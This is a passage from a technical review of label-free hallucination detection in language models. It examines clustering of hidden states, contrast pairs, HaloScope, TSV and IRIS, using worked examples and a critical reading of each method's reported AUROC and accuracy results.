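True and false answers were also closer together than in the example above, on average about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the truth direction instead of 2. If both groups were bell-shaped and equal in size, a split halfway between them would label about 77% of answers correctly, even if the researcher had removed every trace of topic.

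Another problem is that the truth direction changes from one dataset to another. The cosine similarity between directions from different datasets averaged about 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular. Random directions would average about 0.013, so the truth directions are related, but only weakly.

Pooling answers from several sources can make the split less accurate. Suppose two equally large datasets have perpendicular truth directions, each with a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. The best single direction for both lies halfway between them, and the gap along it is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06. Splitting along that direction labels only about 70% of answers correctly, or about 67% with three such datasets. It may be better to cluster each source separately.

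Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. They divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the halves' truth directions. But the halves also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers. If the directions mostly reflected those shared features, they would be just as similar, so the test can't really separate the two explanations. Either explanation would fit the near-random results that *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports for probes on unfamiliar data.

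**Generated answers.** All these measurements come from prepared answers. In Lee and colleagues' pilot on 817 generated answers, the direction found in prepared answers did no better than guessing. It was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction in the generated answers, with a cosine of −0.095. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) also reports that results from earlier, artificial datasets carried over poorly to model-generated text.

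Clustering could still work despite this failure, because it runs directly on the generated answers and doesn't need a direction found elsewhere to transfer. But the failure means we don't know how much of the variance in generated answers relates to truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to prepared answers, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

The geometry suggests that plain k-means on raw hidden states would usually fail to separate true statements from false ones. The only direct attempt so far is the k-means experiment described in the previous section, from *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026). Its result fits this prediction, but it is a weak test because it mixed vectors from different layers. Mao and colleagues used hallucination labels to choose the number of clusters,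 picking the number that brought the clusters' hallucination rates closest to 0% or 100%. They still saw no obvious pattern, although two clusters seemed to have slightly higher hallucination rates than the rest.

Their labels were also noisy because they came from GPT-4.1, which was right 75.2% of the time when the researchers tested it on a standard hallucination benchmark. A fairer test would take one vector per answer from a fixed layer and remove differences in topic first.

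### Contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to remove the effect of topic without knowing what the topics are. They complete each question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts, called a contrast pair, share a topic and differ only in the final word and in whether they are true.

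In a simplified model, the two hidden states are

h_yes = topic + a + s·t + noise
h_no = topic + b − s·t + noise,

where a and b are the effects of the words "Yes" and "No", t is a vector along the truth direction, and s is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. Subtracting the second from the first gives

h_yes − h_no = (a − b) + 2s·t + noise.

The topic cancels out, but the term a − b remains and is the same for every question. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. A threshold at zero needs this step, but k-means doesn't, because shifting every difference by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. The threshold also works best when "Yes" is correct about half of the time, as it was in their balanced datasets.

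Burns and colleagues call the next step contrastive representation clustering: they divide the differences into two groups, one for questions where "Yes" is correct and one for questions where "No" is. The invented example shows how much this can help:

| Vectors to cluster | Variance along topic axis | Variance along truth axis | The split follows | Cluster agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw vectors | 37 | 2 | topic | 50% |
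| topic averages subtracted | 1 | 2 | truth | 84% |
| contrast-pair differences | 2 | 6 | truth | 92% |

Contrast pairs separate the groups better than subtracting the topic averages does. Taking the difference within each pair doubles the gap between the groups but increases the noise's standard deviation only by a factor of √2, assuming the noise in the two texts is independent.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, with up to 1,000 questions each, and averaged the results over five models. Splitting the differences at zero on their top principal component gave 70.1% accuracy. Searching for a direction along which the differences form two clusters gave 70.2%. Their main method, which trains a probe to give the two answers probabilities that sum to 1 and are not both near 0.5, gave 71.2%. Reading the answer from the model's output probabilities gave 67.2%, and a probe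 trained on true labels gave 83.7%.

Simple clustering worked nearly as well as the more elaborate method but was well below the supervised ceiling. Its accuracy also varied by model, from 60.8% for GPT-J to 78.8% for UnifiedQA with the principal-component split. The averages only partly reflect factual truth, since the datasets included tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Burns and colleagues also needed labels to decide which group meant "Yes", because they took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

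*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tests k-means with two clusters on contrast pairs. K-means performed much like the principal-component split in all the experiments, so the choice between these two algorithms seems to matter less than the vectors being split. The experiments also show that contrast pairs don't remove every distraction. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) adds a clustering step to remove more of them.

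Contrast pairs seem to transfer better between datasets than Lee and colleagues' truth directions. Burns and colleagues found that their main method often did about as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on. This may be because they recomputed the "Yes" and "No" averages for each dataset. The two teams also used different models and tasks, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

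Using contrast pairs on free-form answers requires turning each answer into a question with two possible replies. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking "True or false?", and adding each reply in turn. For the Jeddah answer, one prompt in the pair would end in "true" and the other in "false".

This means running the model twice more for every answer. It also changes what the hidden states represent, because the model is now evaluating a finished answer rather than producing one. Burns and colleagues note that the method works only if the model can evaluate the truth of the text and does so. If the model has not learned the capital of Saudi Arabia, the two hidden states may reflect little difference beyond the final word.

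### Are two groups enough?

Two clusters are a natural choice for separating true answers from false ones, but the data may contain more than two groups. In the topic-and-truth example, k-means with four clusters would separate true from false answers within each topic. If someone then identified the two truthful clusters, agreement would be about 84%, without subtracting topic averages.

Hallucinations may also come in several kinds. The best evidence that a detector can benefit from this comes from Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*. Their detector combines hidden states with statistics about the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and gives each answer a soft membership in 64 groups. Each group has its own linear scoring rule. The final score is

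s(x) = log Σ_g π_g(x) e^(s_g(x)),

where π_g(x) is the answer's membership in group g and s_g(x) is its score under that group's rule. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be truthful.

They compared 64 groups with a single group on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | One group (AUROC) | 64 groups (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.727 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.749 | 0.795 |
| CoQA | 0.724 | 0.753 |
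| TyDiQA-GP | 0.706 | 0.744 |

The gains are between 0.03 and 0.05. Performance was slightly worse with 128 groups. Ye and colleagues attribute this to having too little varied data to fill so many groups.

However, FLaG trains on labels, which cover all the training answers in the full version and 20% of them in the semi-supervised version. The groups form as the detector learns from these labels to rank truthful answers above hallucinated ones. The semi-supervised version uses unlabelled answers only afterwards, to adjust the scoring rules. The gains therefore show that a supervised detector benefits from several groups, but not that k-means would find those groups without labels.

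*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) uses k-means to find several kinds of hallucination, but it needs answers labeled as truthful or untruthful. For each question, it subtracts the average hidden state of the untruthful answers from that of the truthful ones. It then clusters these differences and trains a separate probe for each cluster.

Without labels, extra groups make step 3 harder. With two groups, the researcher only has to decide which one is hallucinated, but with 64, each group needs its own decision. Some groups may contain similar numbers of true and false answers, so that neither label fits. Checking ten answers from each group would mean checking 640, more than the 512 unlabelled TruthfulQA answers that Du and colleagues had. With that many checked answers, it would probably be simpler to train an ordinary probe on them.

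## HaloScope: labelling answers by how far they lie from the average

HaloScope, which Du and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, is an influential early example of the label-free approach, and later papers use it as a comparison. Instead of k-means, it uses the distance of each answer's hidden state from the average, both to split the answers into groups and to name the groups. Answers far from the average get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and answers close to it get "truthful".

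### The algorithm

HaloScope starts with N unlabelled answers, each represented by the hidden state of its last token at one layer.

1. Subtract the average vector μ from every hidden state. Call the centred vector of answer i fᵢ.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix F and compute its singular value decomposition, F = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of decreasing variance. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how widely the answers spread along each component.
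3. Give each answer the score

ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩²,

where j runs from 1 to k. The dot product ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the answer's position along component j, measured from the average.

4. Label the answer "hallucinated" if ζᵢ is above a threshold T, and "truthful" otherwise.
5. Train a classifier on the hidden states and these pseudo-labels.

The classifier is a small neural network with one inner layer of 1,024 units. In the original tests, it usually ranked answers better than ζ alone did.

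The factor σⱼ affects the ranking, but 1/k doesn't. The average of ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩² over all N answers is σⱼ²/N, so component j contributes σⱼ³/(kN) to the average score. If σ₁ is twice σ₂, the first component contributes eight times as much as the second. Even with k = 10, a few components can therefore dominate the score. Whitening instead gives every component the same variance.

### Three answers worked through

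Take three invented answers with two-dimensional hidden states (1, 3), (1, 1) and (7, 2). Their average is (3, 2). After centring, the first component is the horizontal axis, with σ₁ = √24 ≈ 4.90, and the second is the vertical axis, with σ₂ = √2 ≈ 1.41. With k = 2, the scores are:

| Answer | Hidden state | Centred | Calculation | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (4.90 × 4 + 1.41 × 1) / 2 | 10.5 |
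| B | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (4.90 × 4 + 1.41 × 1) / 2 | 10.5 |
| C | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | (4.90 × 16 + 1.41 × 0) / 2 | 39.2 |

A threshold of 20 labels C as hallucinated and A and B as truthful. These pseudo-labels are all right if C is the only false answer and all wrong if C is the only true one, because the calculation depends only on C differing from A and B.

A new answer at (−1, 2), scored with the same average and components, has the centred vector (−4, 0). It also scores 39.2 and gets the same label as C, although it lies on the opposite side of the average. K-means with one centre at (1, 2), between A and B, and the other at (7, 2) would group the new answer with A and B, because it is 2 from the first centre and 8 from the second.

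K-means with two clusters divides the answers with one flat boundary. Because HaloScope squares the positions, with k = 1 it draws two parallel boundaries and labels every answer outside them as hallucinated. With more components, the boundary is an ellipsoid in those k directions.

HaloScope can therefore help tell true answers from false ones when the two groups have the same average but different spreads, a pattern k-means would miss. For example, if both groups were bell-shaped along some direction and the false answers spread twice as widely, ranking by squared distance would give an AUROC of about 0.70. However, Lee and colleagues found that true and false answers spread by nearly the same amounts along their main directions, at least in prepared answers. When the spreads are that similar, HaloScope has to rely on the hallucinated group's average being farther from the overall average.

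### What happens when most answers are false

Du and colleagues give a geometric argument for this in their conference slides. If most answers are truthful, the overall average lies close to them, so the truthful answers have short centred vectors. The hallucinated answers lie farther from the average, and the first principal component points towards them because that direction has the most variance.

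The first part of the argument depends on π, the share of hallucinated answers. If the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the overall average lies πD from the truthful average and (1 − π)D from the hallucinated one. At π = 0.1, the hallucinated average is nine times as far from the overall average as the truthful one is. At π = 0.5 the two are equally far from it, and above 0.5 the truthful average is farther.

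Consider the favourable case in which the first component is exactly the truth direction, and let both groups be bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC of the squared score is then

Φ(a)Φ(b) + Φ(−a)Φ(−b), with a = D/√2 and b = (1 − 2π)D/√2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For D = 1.5, roughly the gap that Lee and colleagues measured, this gives:

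| Share of answers that are hallucinated | AUROC of squared score | AUROC of position along truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 72% | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.86 |

The last column applies only if someone knows which end of the direction is the hallucinated one. The 72% row uses the hallucination rate that Valjakka and colleagues found on HotpotQA. Reversing the score in that row would raise its AUROC from 0.37 to 0.63, but reversing it can't help at 50%, because squaring has removed the signal.

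By contrast, the second part of the argument, that the first component points towards the hallucinations, is weaker when hallucinations are rare. The difference between the groups adds π(1 − π)D² to the variance along the truth direction. At π = 0.1 and D = 1.5, this adds only 0.2 to a noise variance of 1. If a difference in topic adds 9 to the variance along another direction, D would have to exceed 10 for the truth direction to be the first component. So the hallucinations need to be rare enough to lie far from the average, but also numerous or distant enough to influence the top components.

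Using several components eases the second requirement, because truth can then affect the score without being the largest source of variation. Lee and colleagues' supervised probe worked fairly well with only the top five components, so the top components can contain a useful signal. But that probe could use the sign of an answer's position along each component, which HaloScope discards.

### The image method behind the score

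HaloScope's score resembles that of SAL, an earlier method for finding images of unfamiliar kinds in an unlabelled collection. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes both methods. SAL represents each image by a gradient, a vector showing how an image classifier's error would change if each of the classifier's weights changed slightly. It then squares the gradient's position along the top singular vector, as HaloScope does with hidden states when k = 1.

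The important difference between SAL and HaloScope is the reference point. SAL measures positions from the average gradient of a separate, labelled set of ordinary images, so unfamiliar images in the unlabelled collection don't affect it. HaloScope measures from the average of the unlabelled mixture, which moves towards the hallucinated answers as π rises.

Du proves that, under certain conditions, unfamiliar images have larger projections on average than ordinary ones. The proof relies on the clean reference point, so it doesn't apply to HaloScope. SAL's AUROC was at least 0.96 on all five sets of test images, whether unfamiliar images made up 5%, 20%, 50% or 90% of the mixture. This doesn't show that HaloScope would be as robust, because SAL also used the labelled ordinary images to train its final classifier.

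Neither the HaloScope paper nor the thesis chapter based on it includes a test that varies the hallucination rate, π. This would have been easy to do with the existing data, by removing some of the true or false answers from the unlabelled set. The original results therefore don't show at what hallucination rate the method starts to fail.

### Rare topics and long answers

An answer can also lie far from the average for reasons other than being false. Suppose 10% of the answers are about a rare topic and lie far from the rest. The model gets 75% of these wrong, but only 25% of the answers on common topics, so 30% of all answers are hallucinated.

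A score that ranked every rare-topic answer first and the others at random would have an AUROC of about 0.61. It would beat guessing only because the model makes more mistakes on the rare topic, and it would also flag the quarter of rare-topic answers that are correct. If the model were more accurate on the rare topic than on the others, the AUROC would fall below 0.5.

Answer length could distort the score in a similar way, if the last token of a long answer tends to have an unusual hidden state. It could also distort the evaluation, because Du and colleagues' similarity-based labels can count correct but wordy answers as hallucinations. If wordy answers also lie far from the average, the score would appear to detect hallucinations when it was detecting length. The prompts ask for concise answers, which probably limits this problem, but the experiments don't measure it.

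HaloScope plots the distribution of ζ for true and false answers only on TydiQA-GP, where the two distributions overlap but separate reasonably well. The method also does best on this dataset, so the plot is weak evidence of how well ζ separates answers on the harder ones.

### The original results

Du and colleagues used four question-answering datasets: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TydiQA-GP. Only the last two include a passage with each question. For each dataset, they set aside a quarter of the question-answer pairs for testing and 100 pairs for validation, and treated the rest as unlabelled. The main tests covered LLaMA-2-7B-chat and OPT-6.7B.

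BLEURT is a language model trained to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT similarity to a reference answer was above 0.5. The AUROCs below therefore measure agreement with this automatic rule, and no person checked whether each answer was true.

| Dataset | Unlabelled answers | LLaMA-2: HaloScope | LLaMA-2: best alternative | OPT: HaloScope | OPT: best alternative |
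|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 512 | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.732 | 0.639 |
| TriviaQA | about 7,400 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| CoQA | about 5,900 | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.712 |
| TydiQA-GP | about 2,700 | 0.940 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.753 |

HaloScope came first in all eight comparisons, but its lead varied a lot. On TriviaQA it led by 0.014 for LLaMA-2 and 0.009 for OPT, though the best alternatives needed ten extra sampled answers per question. On TruthfulQA the best alternative was Burns and colleagues' contrast-pair probe, retrained on the model's own answers.

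The method also worked on larger models, scoring 0.804 on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 0.824 with OPT-13B. With LLaMA-2-7B, it scored 0.794 at finding false sentences in generated biographies and 0.758 on summaries of articles. The retrained contrast-pair probe scored 0.768 and 0.714 on the same two tasks. Later tests by other teams have mostly produced much lower scores for the method.

With LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.810 when trained on true labels for the TruthfulQA answers that HaloScope uses without labels. That is only 0.024 more than HaloScope's 0.786, but the test set had only about 204 answers. If about half of them were hallucinated, an AUROC near 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.03 from the random choice of test questions. A second random division of the data gave HaloScope 0.764. The gap between HaloScope and the supervised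 classifier could easily be twice as large as reported, or close to zero.

**The amount of unlabelled data.** The scores for smaller samples of TruthfulQA answers also suggest a lot of noise:

| Unlabelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.733 |
| 200 | 0.761 |
| 300 | 0.756 |
| 400 | 0.730 |
| 500 | 0.755 |
| 512 | 0.786 |

Du and colleagues conclude that performance drops slightly with less data, but 400 answers did no better than 100, and going from 500 to 512 raised the score by 0.031, more than the reported gap to the ceiling. Twelve extra answers are unlikely to explain that gain, so the headline score of 0.786 may be somewhat lucky. About 0.76 seems a safer estimate for this dataset.

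Du and colleagues also relabelled the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording instead of meaning. HaloScope's score fell to 0.742 on TruthfulQA and 0.915 on TydiQA-GP, but it still came first. Some of the other detectors' scores changed much more. On TruthfulQA, lexical similarity, which compares the wording of several sampled answers, rose from 0.557 to 0.678, while perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model, fell from 0.568 to 0.426. HaloScope's lead over the best alternative on that dataset shrank from 0.107 to 0.064.

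### The number of components and their weights

On TruthfulQA, Du and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 10 and got the best results with a moderate value. They take this as evidence that a small subspace, rather than a single direction, captures hallucinations. It could also mean that the first component mostly reflects something other than truth, and that the next few include directions related to truth.

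Weighting each component by its singular value helped in all four comparisons. Without the weights, AUROC for LLaMA-2-7B-chat dropped from 0.786 to 0.772 on TruthfulQA and from 0.940 to 0.903 on TydiQA-GP. For OPT-6.7B, it dropped from 0.732 to 0.717 on TruthfulQA and from 0.810 to 0.802 on TydiQA-GP. Apart from LLaMA's 0.037 gain on TydiQA-GP, these gains are small given the noise on TruthfulQA.

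### Transfer from TriviaQA

To test whether the components carry over between datasets, Du and colleagues computed them from TriviaQA answers and used them to score the unlabelled TruthfulQA answers. A classifier trained on the resulting pseudo-labels scored 0.763 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.786 when the components came from TruthfulQA itself.

Only the components in this experiment came from TriviaQA. The classifier still trained on TruthfulQA answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a finished classifier works on another dataset without retraining. A company that moved its detector to a new kind of question would want to know that. According to the paper's limitations section, large differences between the unlabelled data and the test data still affect the method.

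HaloScope's components are directions of high variance, which two datasets could share even if their truth directions differ. The successful transfer therefore need not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that truth directions from different datasets are nearly perpendicular, but it is weak evidence that the components represent hallucination itself.

### The 100 validation pairs

Du and colleagues chose the layer, k and T using 100 labelled validation pairs, although they write in the abstract that HaloScope needs no human annotations. The labels came from comparing the model's answers with reference answers. The classifier never trained on these labels, but the settings chosen with them determined which hidden states it received and which pseudo-labels it learned from.

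This is a small amount of labelling. At the speed Dentan and colleagues measured, a person could check 100 short answers in under 20 minutes. The method as tested needs few labels, which would be good enough for many users, but not where nobody can establish the correct answers.

The labels could also matter more than one would expect from so few. With 32 layers, ten values of k and, say, 17 possible thresholds, there are 5,440 settings to choose from. Even if false answers are in the majority and lie closer to the average in most settings, the search may find a layer and a k for which they lie farther out. Using the labels to choose T also gives the method a rough estimate of the share of answers to label hallucinated, which the unlabelled data don't provide. But 100 answers are too few to distinguish settings of similar quality, since the standard error of an AUROC on 100 balanced answers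 is about 0.05.

Results in an appendix suggest that the validation set doesn't explain the whole advantage. Du and colleagues created the pseudo-labels with other scores instead of ζ and tuned those versions on the same 100 labelled pairs. The distance from the average, ζ, was still the best of the scores they tried. On TruthfulQA it gave 0.786, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the retrained contrast-pair probe. On TydiQA-GP it gave 0.940, compared with 0.771 and 0.828.

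The paper doesn't show how HaloScope performs without any labels, because the appendices include no tests with a smaller validation set or with fixed settings chosen without one. It also doesn't compare HaloScope with an ordinary probe trained directly on the 100 labelled validation answers. If that probe did about as well, the unlabelled answers would be adding little.

Later versions of *HaloScope* also use labels to decide which end of the score means "hallucinated". The original assumes it is the high end. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) uses its validation set to decide, while *OpenHalDet*, whose authors include Du and Li, uses its training labels and leaves out the singular-value weights. Using labels for this choice protects the method when most answers are false, but it replaces the assumption that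 made labels seem unnecessary.

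## What ties the pseudo-labels to truth

K-means numbers its two groups 1 and 2, and which group gets which number depends only on the order of the starting centres. Swapping the numbers changes neither the boundary nor the total squared distance that k-means minimises. The sign of a principal component is just as arbitrary, because v₁ and −v₁ describe the same axis and software may return either.

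Naming the clusters the wrong way round reverses every pseudo-label. If a detector trained with the right names has an AUROC of 0.8, training on the reversed labels gives essentially the same classifier with its scores reversed. It ranks every pair of answers in the opposite order, so its AUROC is 0.2. The detector still contains the same information, but someone who trusted it would throw out correct answers and keep false ones.

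Deciding which cluster to call hallucinated takes something besides the vectors: an assumption, a few checked answers, the model's own assessment of its answers or a source text. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual scores for judging a clustering measure how well separated the groups are, and that good separation doesn't guarantee that the groups mean anything.

Naming the groups correctly also can't fix a bad grouping. If the two groups are two topics, the best choice of names just labels the topic on which the model makes more mistakes as hallucinated.

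### Assuming that hallucinations are the minority

The cheapest option is to call the smaller group "hallucinated". This needs no labels, but it fails whenever the model is wrong more often than it is right, as on HotpotQA. It can also fail on ordinary text. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, had people check Wikipedia-style sentences written by six models, and kept only the sentences on which two annotators agreed:

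| Model | Sentences | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 572 | 30.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 566 | 32.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 565 | 43.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 617 | 49.9% |
| Falcon-40B | 521 | 50.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 596 | 55.2% |

Even with a perfect clustering, the minority rule would mislabel the clusters for two of the six models. It would fail by a single sentence for Falcon-40B and succeed by the same margin for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

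Whether hallucinations are in the minority also depends on the unit of text. Su and colleagues count a passage as hallucinated if any of its sentences is. GPT-J's passages average 2.75 sentences, so if its errors were independent, about 63% of its passages would contain at least one. Errors probably bunch together, which would lower that figure, but most passages could easily count as false even when most sentences are true.

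Clustering errors make the rule less reliable still, because they pull the group sizes towards each other. If a share π of the answers is hallucinated and each answer lands in the wrong group with probability e, the expected share in the hallucinated group is

1/2 + (π − 1/2)(1 − 2e).

With π = 0.45 and e = 0.4, this is 0.49. In a sample of 512 answers, chance alone would make the hallucinated group the larger one about a third of the time. K-means makes this worse because it tends to produce groups of similar size.

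HaloScope replaces the comparison of sizes with a comparison of distances from the average, which also tends to fail when most answers are false.

### Checking a few answers

A person can instead check some answers picked at random and use the results to name the groups. Each checked answer in group 1 counts as a vote for calling that group "hallucinated" if it is false, or "truthful" if it is true.

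Let p be the cluster agreement under the correct names. Each vote is then right with probability p, and with 11 votes the majority is wrong when at most five are right:

P(wrong) = Σ C(11, j) pʲ(1 − p)¹¹⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to 5,

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of 11. At p = 0.7 this is about 8%, and at p = 0.55 about 37%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Cluster agreement | 1 checked answer | 11 checked answers | 101 checked answers |
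|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% wrong | 37% wrong | 16% wrong |
| 60% | 40% wrong | 25% wrong | 2% wrong |
| 70% | 30% wrong | 8% wrong | under 0.1% wrong |
| 80% | 20% wrong | 1% wrong | under 0.1% wrong |

Reducing the risk of a wrong name to 5% takes about 15 checked answers when agreement is 70% and about 270 when it is 55%. The clusterings most worth naming therefore need the fewest labels. A wrong name also does less damage to a poor clustering, since it only lowers agreement from 55% to 45%.

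Eleven answers are too few to show whether the clustering is any good. If eight of the 11 votes agree, the 95% confidence interval for cluster agreement runs from about 39% to 94%. The estimate is also biased upward, because the researcher picks the name that fits the checked answers better. A worthless clustering, with true agreement of 50%, would average 62% agreement on those 11 answers. Measuring agreement fairly requires a separate set of checked answers.

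### TSV: 32 labels and a steering vector

Someone who has checked a few dozen answers can use them for more than naming the clusters. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses them to change the hidden states so that true and false answers form two clusters. The method is called the "Truthfulness Separator Vector" (TSV).

TSV runs the question and the finished answer through the model again, and at one fairly early layer it adds the same vector to the hidden state of every token:

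h ← h + λv.

Here v is a list of 4,096 learned numbers, and the strength λ is 5. The later layers then process the shifted hidden states. The model's weights stay fixed, and the answer doesn't change because the model has already written it.

At the final layer, TSV takes the last token's hidden state and rescales it to length 1. Call the result r. Two more vectors of length 1, the prototypes μ_true and μ_hal, mark the centres of the two clusters. The probability that the answer is truthful is

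p = e^(κ μ_true·r) / (e^(κ μ_true·r) + e^(κ μ_hal·r)), with κ = 10.

If r has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the truthful prototype and 0.4 with the hallucinated one, p is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

On TruthfulQA, the first stage of TSV trains on 32 labelled answers. Over 20 passes, it adjusts v to make each answer's correct label more probable and gradually moves each prototype towards the average of its class. Each prototype is assigned to a class from the start, so there is no need to work out later which label belongs to which group.

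**Assigning the unlabelled answers.** The second stage gives each unlabelled answer i a soft label qᵢ, split between "truthful" and "hallucinated". It uses optimal transport, a method for distributing a fixed total at the lowest cost. The cost is

−Σᵢ [qᵢ(true) log pᵢ(true) + qᵢ(hal) log pᵢ(hal)],

so a label is expensive when the detector considers it improbable. The average of the soft labels must also match the proportions of true and false answers among the 32 labelled ones. A small extra term keeps the labels slightly soft and allows a fast solution by repeated rescaling.

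Take four invented answers, and suppose half of the labelled answers were hallucinated. A simple cut-off at 0.5 would call all four truthful. Optimal transport has to label two of them hallucinated, so it picks the two with the lowest probabilities:

| Answer | Detector's p(truthful) | Label from optimal transport | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | truthful | 0.11 |
| B | 0.8 | truthful | 0.22 |
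| C | 0.7 | hallucinated | 1.20 |
| D | 0.6 | hallucinated | 0.92 |

**Filtering by confidence.** The last column measures how strongly each answer's label conflicts with the detector's own prediction. TSV keeps only the 128 answers with the lowest values, adds them to the labelled set, and trains for another 20 passes. In the example, the filter would first drop C and D, the answers that the fixed proportions had relabelled.

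This probably explains why the assumed proportions hardly matter. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.842 with the proportions from the labelled set, 0.843 with the true proportions and 0.832 with a 50–50 split. They also credit the filter for these small differences.

When the filter kept 128 answers, 95.3% of their pseudo-labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. With the largest selections tested, accuracy fell to 81.8% and 87.0%, respectively.

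The results below are AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The ceiling is TSV trained on true labels for all the answers:

| Dataset | Labelled answers | Labelled answers only | With pseudo-labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 32 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 64 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 64 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

On TruthfulQA, TSV comes within 0.013 of its ceiling, a gap well within the noise on that small test set. The gap is somewhat larger on the other three datasets. TSV also beats SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.782 with every training answer labelled.

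Most of the performance comes from the few labelled answers, and the pseudo-labels add between 0.03 and 0.05. Without the steering vector, the prototypes scored 0.522 on TruthfulQA, and adding pseudo-labels left the score almost unchanged at 0.520. The unsteered hidden states did contain information about truth, since SAPLMA performed fairly well on them, but the simple two-cluster description didn't fit them until labelled examples had reshaped them.

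TSV also needs more than its headline 32 labels. Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled pairs for validation, including to choose the layer for each dataset. The scores also depend on how answers are marked. TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 when GPT-4o judged which answers were true, instead of an automatic similarity score. TSV still scored higher than the other detectors they compared, including SAPLMA at 0.707.

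### IRIS: the model's own verdict

A third option is to ask the model whether a statement is true. The direction of its reply is already fixed, because a stated probability of 0.9 can only mean "probably correct".

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) builds a detector called IRIS on this idea:

1. Ask the model to reason about the statement and then answer TRUE or FALSE. Save the hidden state of the reply's last token at the last layer.
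2. Ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the statement is correct. Use this number as a soft pseudo-label.
3. Train a small network to predict the pseudo-label from the hidden state, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

IRIS takes its pseudo-labels from the model's verdict on each statement, so it does not cluster statements or name the clusters. For example, the model assigns very high confidence to the statement that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal, a British chemistry prize, so this statement gets a pseudo-label near 1.

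The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check statements from three datasets. True-False contains mainly Azaria and Mitchell's simple factual statements, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains the sentences that Su and colleagues had people check. The table gives average accuracy, not AUROC:

| Method | Trained on true labels? | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
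|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | no | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Asking the model, with reasoning | no | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| CCS, Burns and colleagues' contrast-pair probe | no | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| MIND, described below | no | 52.4% | 50.7% | 54.1% |
| SAPLMA | yes | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Ceiling: IRIS's hidden states with true labels | yes | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS is within a point of its ceiling on True-False, but 6 points below it on HaluEval2 and 9 points below on HELM. One would expect this pattern if the verdict is a good label for well-known facts but a poor one for harder material.

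Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. In the full HELM data, 70% of GPT-J's sentences and 68% of OPT's are truthful, so a detector that labeled every sentence truthful would do about as well as IRIS, which scored 69.6% and 68.4%. IRIS did much better than this baseline on the other four models. On the open-domain part of HaluEval2, IRIS, SAPLMA and the ceiling all scored 93.22%, which suggests that all three gave every statement the same label.

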